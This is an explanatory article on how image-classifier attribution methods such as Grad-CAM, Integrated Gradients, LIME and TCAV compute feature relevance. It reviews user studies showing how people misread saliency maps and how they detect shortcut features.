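# How People Misread Feature Relevance in Saliency and Concept Explanations of Image Classifiers

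## What a saliency map shows

A saliency map marks the regions of an image scored as relevant to the output of an image classifier, a program that labels images. Most people encounter it as a heatmap over a photograph, with warm colours on a dog's muzzle, for example, when the classifier has labelled the photograph "dog". An attribution method gives each pixel or region its score, which is called its relevance. Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in classifiers, and a doctor may see one beside an automated diagnosis. Saliency maps are common. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, reports more than 20,000 citations for one attribution method, Grad-CAM.

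People draw many conclusions from a highlighted region, such as that it is evidence for the class, that it caused the decision, or that the model is right. Attribution methods compute different things, so whether a map supports any of these conclusions depends on the method used.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of these numbers. In a convolutional network, the kind of classifier behind most early work on saliency maps, they pass through a series of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical network with eight layers, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its first layer slides 96 small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map,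 a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. The layer then sets negative responses to zero (ReLU) and keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Later layers do much the same to the feature maps from the layer before. In this network, the second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and the fifth to whole objects.

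The final layers combine these features into one number per class, the class score, which engineers also call a logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The softmax function converts a classifier's scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a classifier has only two classes and gives "cab" a score of 2.5 and "bus" a score of 1.5. The probability of "cab" is then 0.73. If something in the image lowers the bus score to 0.5, the probability of "cab" rises to 0.88, although the cab score has not changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores to generate images typical of a class, because maximising the probability can simply lower the scores of other classes.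 A saliency map of the cab score therefore leaves out whatever counted against "bus". Contrastive maps, which compare two classes, are meant to show this missing evidence.

The networks of 2013 have been superseded, but *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still describes a recognition model as a feature extractor followed by a classifier head. The survey includes vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

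### What the attribution methods compute

The oldest of the methods in common use takes a gradient. Simonyan and colleagues asked how fast the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly and everything else stays as it is. The relevance of a pixel is the size of that slope:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}} \right|$$

where $I_{ij}$ is the pixel's value in one colour channel. A bright pixel in the map is thus one where a small change would move the score a lot, in either direction, since the bars discard the sign. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tested the idea by drawing boxes around objects with the help of the maps. Their entry in a 2013 localisation contest had an error of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, which had learned from hand-drawn boxes. That is a good result for a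 method with no training in localisation. It also leaves plenty of images in which the sensitive pixels were a poor guide to the object's outline. The looser reading has survived all the same. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, defines the gradient map correctly and then glosses a high-gradient pixel as one the network is "looking at".

A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference image, the baseline $x'$, to the actual image $x$:

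$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the slope of the output $F$ with respect to pixel $i$, measured a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. The relevances of all the pixels add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The baseline represents "nothing there", and for object recognition they proposed a black image. With that baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any pixel that is already black, so the pixel receives no relevance whatever the model does with it, even if it is part of the object, such as a black cat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, consider the black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average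 one.

Grad-CAM moves the calculation from the pixels to the feature maps of a late layer. For each feature map $A^k$, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over all places in the map to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$. They then add the maps up with these weights and drop whatever is negative:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

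For the convolutional networks VGG and AlexNet, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across. Stretching this grid over the image creates the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture, so any detail finer than a cell is an effect of the stretching. But the map does depend on the class. For a picture with a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained one region for "cat" and another for "dog", while earlier pixel-level methods gave nearly the same picture for both.

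Occlusion measures relevance without gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The relevance of a patch is the drop in that probability when the patch is replaced, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{patch replaced}})$. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball", matching a ball elsewhere in the picture. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A map of the strongest responses would therefore have marked a different part of the car from a map of what the output depends on.

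LIME generalises occlusion. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out many random combinations of patches, and run the classifier on each altered image. They then fit a simple weighted sum, $g(z') = \sum_i w_i z'_i$, in which $z'_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is present and 0 if it is grey. Altered images closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weight $w_i$ is the relevance of patch $i$. The weights summarise the classifier's behaviour around one image, and a feature that matters there may not matter elsewhere. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even there, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully.

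Layer-wise relevance propagation, finally, starts from the output and shares it out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for neural networks and for an older family of classifiers. Each unit in the network passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

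$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to unit $k$. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the output. A positive value means evidence for the class and a negative one evidence against it. Bach and colleagues are frank that conservation alone does not settle the answer. Several ways of sharing out the relevance satisfy it, and one of their examples gives every input the same sign as the prediction, which they call unrealistic for many problems.

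Sarpong and Commey treat all six methods as current and also cover refinements of most of them. For transformers, researchers have extended relevance propagation to the attention layers, which control how much each patch draws on the others. The attention weights alone are a weaker guide, because quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

### One image, three answers

A classifier small enough to calculate by hand shows how much hangs on the choice of method. Suppose that the score for "cab" depends on two regions of a photograph, the body of the car and a printed caption. Each region has a single brightness value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), $b$ for the body and $c$ for the caption, and the score is

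$$S_{\text{cab}} = 3b + c$$

In the photograph at hand $b = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, so the score is 2.5. Which region is more relevant?

| Question | Car body | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply does the score rise with the region's brightness? | 3 | 1 |
| How much does the score fall if the region turns black (0)? | 1.5 | 1 |
| How much does the score fall if the region turns mid-grey (0.5)? | 0 | 0.5 |

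The gradient assigns the body three times as much relevance as the caption. Occlusion with a black patch keeps the order but narrows the ratio to one and a half. A mid-grey patch reverses the order because the body is already mid-grey, so covering it changes nothing and the caption gets all the relevance. Integrated Gradients behaves the same way. With a black baseline, it gives 1.5 for the body and 1 for the caption, which add up to the full score of 2.5. With a mid-grey baseline, it gives 0 and 0.5, which add up to the difference between 2.5 and the baseline's score of 2. Layer-wise relevance propagation with the rule above also gives 1.5 and 1.

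All of these numbers are correct for the same formula and the same photograph. What a relevance score measures depends on the chosen method and its settings. The finished picture shows only the scores, so someone who sees the caption bright and the car dark cannot tell from the colours that the comparison was with a grey patch.

The cab score is an easy case because it is a plain sum. When features work together, the methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sarpong and Commey use $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, so the output is 1 but would be 0 if either input were 0. Against a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because removing either one reduces the output to 0, so the relevances add up to twice the output. If the baseline is (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Sarpong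 and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap should be presented with them. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing.

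Drawing the map involves further choices. If brightening a region lowers the class score, a gradient map drawn from absolute values shows that region as bright. Grad-CAM discards negative values and leaves it dark. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives it a negative value, which a two-colour map can show as evidence against the class. In their image examples, Ribeiro and colleagues show the patches with positive weight for a class and grey out the rest. A viewer who does not know which convention applies cannot tell whether a bright region raises or lowers the score, or whether a dark one is irrelevant or counts against the class.

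### Concepts instead of pixels

A saliency map applies to only one image. To learn whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, someone would have to look through many maps and judge whether the bright area in each is "the stripes". Concept explanations avoid this by describing a model in terms of properties that many images share, such as stripes or the colour red.

The best-known procedure is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and applied it to the convolutional networks GoogLeNet and Inception V3. To find the concept vector for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations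 at a chosen layer, which are a long list of numbers for each photograph. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

The next step is again a slope. For a photograph $x$ of a zebra, Kim and colleagues calculate how the zebra score changes when the activations move a very small distance in the direction of the concept vector:

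$$S_{\text{striped}}(x) = \nabla h_{\text{zebra}}(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the activations and $h_{\text{zebra}}$ for the zebra score as a function of them. The TCAV score is the share of the zebra photographs for which this number is positive. If the score rises for 90 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9.

A score of 0.9 means that a small move toward stripes raises the zebra score for 90% of the photographs. It is easily misread as meaning that stripes make up 90% of the zebra score. The calculation uses only the sign of each slope, so a concept that slightly raises the class score in every photograph gets 1, while a concept that raises it a great deal in half of them gets 0.5. The small move is in the activations, and no stripes are added to the photographs themselves.

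TCAV can find concepts where none exist, because any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras at one layer.

To see what a concept is, people usually get concept images, which are images or patches chosen because they activate the model similarly. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, which Kim and colleagues connect with the suits and ties of executives. The human viewer makes that connection. Zeiler and Fergus give an example in which the obvious guess would have been wrong. The nine patches that most activated one feature map in the fifth layer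 of their network seemed to have little in common. Projecting the activity back onto the pixels showed that the feature map was responding to the grass behind the objects.

### Five readings of a highlight

If a saliency map of the cab photograph marked the caption brightly, a viewer could draw at least five different conclusions.

- The classifier used the caption. This is a claim about dependence: with a different caption, the output could have been different. If captions go with classes in the training data, the caption would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class there but does not define it.
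- A particular property of the caption mattered. It might be the word, the white letters or merely a sharp edge at the bottom of the picture. A map gives a location, and as Müller puts it, it tells users where but not what. Some properties have no location at all. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro": no selection of patches can express that.
- The caption supports "cab". Class evidence is a feature that favours one class over the alternatives. A caption that raises the cab score and the bus score equally is relevant to both and favours neither.
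- The caption caused the decision. The claim here concerns a causal effect on the output, that is, the change in the output when somebody alters the caption and holds everything else fixed. It also implies that the change would have been large enough to matter.
- The model is right. This goes beyond the classifier altogether, to what is actually in the photograph.

The cab formula confirms only the first reading, that the score depends on the caption. Without the score for "bus", we can't tell whether the caption favours "cab" over "bus", or whether "cab" would still have won with the caption blacked out and its score down to 1.5. The formula also has no term for whether the vehicle is actually a cab.

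### Wrong maps and wrong readings

A saliency map may misdescribe the classifier, or a person may misread an accurate map. The first problem is a lack of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. The gradients of the cab score are 3 for the body and 1 for the caption, so a map that swapped them would be unfaithful. If the map showed them correctly, someone could still wrongly infer that the body contributed three times as much to this score as the caption. Measured from a black baseline, the body contributed 1.5 and the caption 1.

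Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that suppresses negative signals on the way back through the network, is the method most often suspected of the first kind of error. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested it by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. The maps hardly changed, so they could not be describing what the network had learned, all of which is held in the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the outcome depends on the task. On composite images in which only one of several objects determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the correct object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. This result weakens the case against the method but does not refute it. Sarpong and Commey sensibly conclude that a method should pass such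 a test on the data in question, but that passing does not make its maps informative.

The two errors are not always easy to tell apart. Sundararajan and colleagues count the zero gradient on a flat stretch as a defect of the gradient method. Zero is the correct slope there, and it becomes an error only when someone presents it or takes it as the answer to whether the feature mattered. The instability of gradient maps is similarly ambiguous. An unnoticeable change to the image can alter the map substantially without changing the prediction, because the slope of such a network jumps from one region of its input space to the next. Both maps may be correct as slopes, but it is a mistake to read either as the model's settled reason for the label.

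To tell the errors apart, researchers need to establish which features are relevant without relying on the explanation. For the cab score, they can read this from the formula. For a network with millions of weights, they have to build known relevance into the data, as Kim and colleagues did by printing captions on photographs, or find it by changing the input and measuring how the score changes. But a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of an unusual input, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method, so they turned to mathematical requirements instead.

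Better methods would reduce the first kind of error, but not necessarily the second. Müller notes that automated measures of how faithful a map is to the model typically don't match the results of user studies in which people have to work with the maps.

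## Telling which feature the model used

The least a person can conclude from a highlighted region is that the classifier used it. When Kim and colleagues showed people saliency maps of captioned photographs, the participants picked the more important of two features hardly more often than chance. Yet in other experiments, maps helped people discover that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The results differ partly because of the maps, and partly because of the shortcut and the participants' task.

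### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. They varied how reliable the word was. At a noise level of zero, every captioned cab had the word "cab". At 30 percent, each picture had a 30 percent chance of having a random word such as "rabbit" instead, and at 100 percent all the words were random. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. Where the captions were reliable, a network could learn to recognise a cab by the car, the word or both, and high training accuracy would be consistent with all three.

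Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions to establish which feature it relied on. A network should still do well if it relied on the objects and fail if it relied on the captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high at every noise level, so they concluded that all four networks used the car more than the caption. Accuracy on cucumbers was higher the less reliable the captions had been in training. The TCAV scores for the two features followed the same pattern.

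Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged maps of the networks trained at 0 and 100 percent noise. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many copies of a picture, each with a little random noise added. Each worker saw maps of only one network and did six tasks in random order, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated how important the pictured object and the caption each were to the model on a ten-point scale, and gave a confidence rating from one to five.

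The maps correctly conveyed which feature was more important 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers' ratings of the two features either did not differ reliably or favoured the wrong one. For cabs, workers who saw maps of the network trained on reliable captions rated the caption as more important than the car. With the network trained on random captions, they saw no clear difference, although those captions carried no information about the class. Workers were highly confident about equally often when they were right and when they were wrong.

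### Unfaithful maps or misread ones

Kim and colleagues put the failure down to the maps, but their design doesn't settle whether the maps or the readers were at fault.

The maps may have been unfaithful, marking lettering that the network ignored. Lettering has many sharp edges, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline favours white letters over dark ones. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes a test with watermarked photographs, also concludes that conspicuous features affect explanations more than informative ones do.

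The workers may instead have misread accurate maps. To judge how much a caption mattered, they had to add up the relevance over the whole caption, but the brightest spot draws the eye. Suppose that Integrated Gradients gives each of a caption's 1,000 pixels a relevance of 0.002 and each of a car's 20,000 pixels a relevance of 0.0003. The caption is almost seven times as bright as the car, but the caption's relevance adds up to 2 and the car's to 6, so the car contributed three times as much. SmoothGrad maps pose a different problem because they show slopes, which are not quite what the workers had to rate.

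The ground truth is also open to question. High accuracy without captions shows that the network could recognise a cab from the car alone, but the caption may still have influenced it when present, since a network trained on reliable captions might use either. Putting the word "cucumber" on a cab would have tested this directly. Kim and colleagues call their ground truth approximate, and some of the workers who favoured the caption may have been less wrong than the scoring implies. This cannot explain the whole result, because even at 100 percent noise, where a network had nothing to learn from the captions, the workers did not see that the car mattered more.

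Whenever workers identified the right feature from one method's maps, they failed to identify it from the other's. Each worker rated both kinds of map for the same network, so their answers depended on the maps rather than on a fixed habit, such as always favouring the text. The overall figure therefore probably averages conditions in which the maps helped and conditions in which they misled, and few workers may have been guessing.

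The 52 percent figure is also rough. Fifty workers with six tasks each make 300 pairs of ratings. If the 52 percent refers to these, workers gave 156 right answers, compared with 150 expected by chance. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way, and larger if each worker's answers tend to be similar. No group rated the photographs without maps, so we don't know what people would have assumed without them. The experiment is good evidence that these maps did not reliably show people which of two features mattered more. But it covers only two methods and two extreme noise levels, so it does not give a general success rate for saliency maps.

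In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a later chapter that describes the experiment, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write that users who received TCAV scores almost always identified the right feature. The original paper describes no such group. Its workers saw only maps, and its result for TCAV is that the scores matched the known relevance. The chapter gives no number of participants, percentage or procedure for the people said to have seen scores. It also gives a figure as 52 percent of the users where the original gives 52 percent of the time, and it says that one network relied on the text and the other on the object, although in the original both relied more on the car when classifying cabs. Been Kim is an author of both, so the claim may rest on unpublished data, but without those data it is not evidence about how people read TCAV scores. Success would not be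 surprising, since a person given one score for "caption" and another for "image" only has to compare two numbers.

### Snow, leaves and foxes

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It was a linear classifier that took its features from an early layer of an Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

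The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

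That is a large change, but nearly half of the students had suspected the snow before they saw any explanation, and the classifier's two mistakes were a strong hint. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so part of the gain may have come from the second look.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the task with separate groups and a stricter measure, forward prediction, in which people predict the model's output. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's output and a map. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs without maps, so they had to have learned a rule. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of whatever stands out visually in a photograph, computed without the classifier,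 to check whether any map would make people pay more attention. In the husky task, half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so people who simply recognised the animals would score about 50 percent.

| Percentage of outputs predicted correctly in the last round | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
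| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map in the husky task. After only five examples, people with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 78 percent of the outputs, compared with 56 percent for people without maps. These results confirm Ribeiro and colleagues' result under much better conditions. However, about one prediction in six was still wrong at the end, even though snow is a simple shortcut.

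The leaves came from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape. The task involved no shortcut. Laypeople had to discover a strategy that worked, using details such as veins and leaf margins. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, though less than the best methods had with the huskies. Grad-CAM, which had been good at pointing to snow, gave no significant benefit, plausibly because veins are smaller than the cells of its coarse grid.

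For the fox task, Colin and colleagues chose two classes, kit fox and red fox, that the convolutional network ResNet50 often confuses, and again showed equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. People who saw maps from any of the six methods did no better than the group without maps. Colin and colleagues first suspected that the maps were unfaithful, but a standard measure of faithfulness did not explain where maps helped and where they failed. In the husky and leaf tasks, some of the methods that scored best on this measure were among the least useful to people. The visual similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes predicted usefulness better. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, a person learns where the difference may lie but still can't tell which fox the model will choose.

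SmoothGrad, which was also used in the caption experiment, raised people's accuracy by 15 percentage points with the wolves, so the workers' trouble with the captions can't mean that its maps are unreadable in general. The tasks differed in a way that probably matters. Colin and colleagues' participants saw both classes, saw the classifier err, and could compare a husky in snow with a husky on grass. Workers in the caption experiment saw four photographs of one class, each containing both an object and a caption, and had to rank two features that might both be bright. It is much easier to notice that a map has marked the snow and left out the animal than to weigh one bright region against another.

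### Noticing a shortcut and rejecting the model

Someone who notices that a classifier uses a shortcut may still approve it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network labeled 97 percent of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it almost certainly relied on the background.

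The saliency maps showed that the model relied on the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with a reference map of the background's relevance, using a visual similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps each scored 0.83, and the Integrated Gradients maps scored 0.85. Against a stricter reference, which gave all the relevance to the background and none to the animal, they scored 0.62, 0.63 and 0.70, respectively.

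In the test with people, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs of different breeds, the model's predictions and one of the three kinds of map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noted that this model's map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

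Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. Their reasons show that they relied far more on the visibly wrong predictions than on the maps. A model with a shortcut can name every breed correctly when each dog appears against the background the model associates with its breed, so to reject that model, a person has to give an odd-looking map more weight than a row of right answers. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that the task encouraged participants to rely on the labels, because people are familiar with dogs. In a field where participants could not check the labels, they might have used the maps more, or might not have known which parts of the image the maps should highlight.

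### Shortcuts that people do not suspect

The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study knew that classifiers can learn accidental patterns, but a hospital engineer inspecting a new model may have no particular pattern in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three shortcuts in one class: a small text tag such as a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The models were a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

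They checked the known relevance more directly than Kim and colleagues did with their test without captions. They added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the shortcut's class. If more than 85 percent moved, they treated the network as relying on the shortcut. If fewer than 10 percent moved for every class and shortcut, they treated it as normal.

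The maps of the dog classifier did not reliably show whether the network used the tag. SmoothGrad maps of the network that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.76 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, but maps of the normal network, which did not use the tag, reached 0.73. For the plain gradient, the order was reversed, with 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the one that did not. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, 0.66 against 0.53 for SmoothGrad. These errors are in the maps before anyone reads them. They also make the first explanation of the caption experiment more credible, that a map may mark lettering whether or not the network uses it.

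Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers for deployment, on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told half of the participants beforehand about possible shortcuts. Each participant saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or the predictions alone.

| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
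|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that with a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the shortcut model. This conclusion holds if an effective explanation must lead people to reject the model. But the table also shows that, without a warning, SmoothGrad maps lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from showing the predictions alone. People became unsure of a model they would otherwise have recommended. Müller counts this study among those in which maps helped people detect a bias, while the study's own abstract describes the methods as ineffective. The two assessments differ mainly because Müller counts a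 smaller effect as help.

TCAV's advantage is also smaller than it looks. Warned participants with TCAV scores gave the normal model a median rating of 3 and the shortcut model a 2. With SmoothGrad maps, the ratings were 4 and 3. The gap is one point in both cases, so TCAV made people more sceptical of both models but not clearly better at telling them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but ratings of 2 and 3 are far from the near-perfect performance that Yeh and colleagues report for people with TCAV scores.

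### When a map reveals a shortcut

A shortcut is easiest to find when it occupies a definite place in the image. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 tests on dog photographs, the similarity between SmoothGrad maps and the ideal map was 0.76 when the shortcut was a tag and 0.30 when it was a blurred background. On hand X-rays, the figures were 0.66 and 0.20. Even an accurate map could only have marked the whole background, and a person would have had to guess that its sharpness mattered, though they would more naturally have suspected its colour or content.

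The shortcut also has to be in a different part of the image from the features that define the class. Snow is next to the wolf, so a map can mark one without the other. This wasn't possible in the fox task, because the regions that distinguish a kit fox from a red fox are parts of the foxes themselves. The caption was separate from the cab, but the workers had to compare the relevance of the two, and a clear border between two bright regions doesn't show which is more relevant.

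To find a shortcut on a saliency map, people have to inspect images that contain it. A reviewer who never sees an X-ray with a tag, for example, can't find the tag on the map. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of images without the shortcut showed no conclusive sign of it. They advise anyone who wants to confirm a suspicion to choose images that contain the suspected feature and to compute the map for the class associated with it. This advice is sound, but it only helps people who already suspect a particular feature.

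Their own results leave some room for doubt. For images without a tag, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps did differ between the normal and the shortcut network, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their rule of thumb. In practice, though, a reviewer usually has one model and no shortcut-free version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts, but it tests the explanation methods without human participants.

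More recently, *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a network trained on images with a marker planted in one class. On marked images, the brightest point of the gradient map fell on the marker 96 percent of the time, and the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map always did. On clean images, the Grad-CAM map still peaked at the marker's usual place 92 percent of the time, and the gradient map did so 56 percent of the time. A bright spot where there is nothing to see might well make people suspicious, even without being warned. But the test did not include people, and it depends on the marker always being in the same place.

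Suspicion helps even when the feature is easy to see. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) encourages it in the instructions, where participants read about the wolves and the snow. They then go through the concepts that two classifiers use, one at a time, and mark those that seem irrelevant or miss the object. The researchers added some of the concepts as decoys. This task removes the hardest part of the search because it presents each candidate feature separately. Participants still have to judge whether the feature belongs to the class, which requires knowledge of the subject more than skill at reading a map.

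In Müller's review, saliency maps helped most consistently when people used them to detect biases. Overall, the results were much more mixed. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 55 percent found a benefit in at least one condition, 70 percent found no effect in at least one, and 30 percent found that people performed worse with maps.

Müller cites a 2023 study by Achtibat and colleagues in which maps helped people establish that a model relied on an artefact, but were less helpful for establishing that it did not. This fits the cases where maps highlighted tags that the network ignored. So a person who has been warned about captions and then finds one highlighted should still remove or change the caption and check whether the output changes.

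Experts can also stop looking for faults too early. In another study from Müller's review, Balayn and colleagues interviewed professional developers in 2022. The developers found maps useful for forming and testing hypotheses about a model's features, but after finding one apparent fault in a few examples, they tended not to look for others. A few maps that highlight snow can show that a shortcut is worth testing, but not how many of the model's decisions depend on it.

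## Where the model responded and what it responded to

A saliency map that marks a bird's wing shows where the classifier responded, but not whether it responded to the wing's colour, texture, shape or contrast with the sky, because these all occupy the same pixels. A person who concludes from the map that the classifier recognised the bird by its red wing has assumed that the colour mattered, and may be wrong even if the map is accurate.

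### One location, several properties

A better attribution method would not necessarily help. Let $r$ be 1 if a patch of the image is red and 0 otherwise, and let $o$ be 1 if the patch is round and 0 otherwise. Three classifiers calculate a class score from $r$ and $o$, and all three receive the same photograph with a red, round patch.

| Class score | Drop when a grey square covers the patch | Score for a blue, round patch | Score for a red, square patch |
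|---|---|---|---|
| $2r$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $2o$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $r + o$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Occlusion gives the patch a relevance of 2 in every case, so the three maps are identical, and all are correct. Telling the classifiers apart requires changing the colour while keeping the shape, or the reverse. A gradient contains slightly more information because it has separate values for red, green and blue at each pixel, but the map Simonyan and colleagues proposed keeps only the largest of the three.

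A classifier can respond to a property of the whole image, such as its average brightness. Suppose a class score is the average brightness of all the pixels. The gradient is then the same at every pixel, so the gradient map is a flat colour. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel its brightness divided by the number of pixels, so its map is a faint copy of the photograph. If the photograph shows a white swan on a dark lake, the map highlights the swan. A viewer would naturally conclude that the classifier had responded to the swan, although an equally bright boat of the same size would have given the same score.

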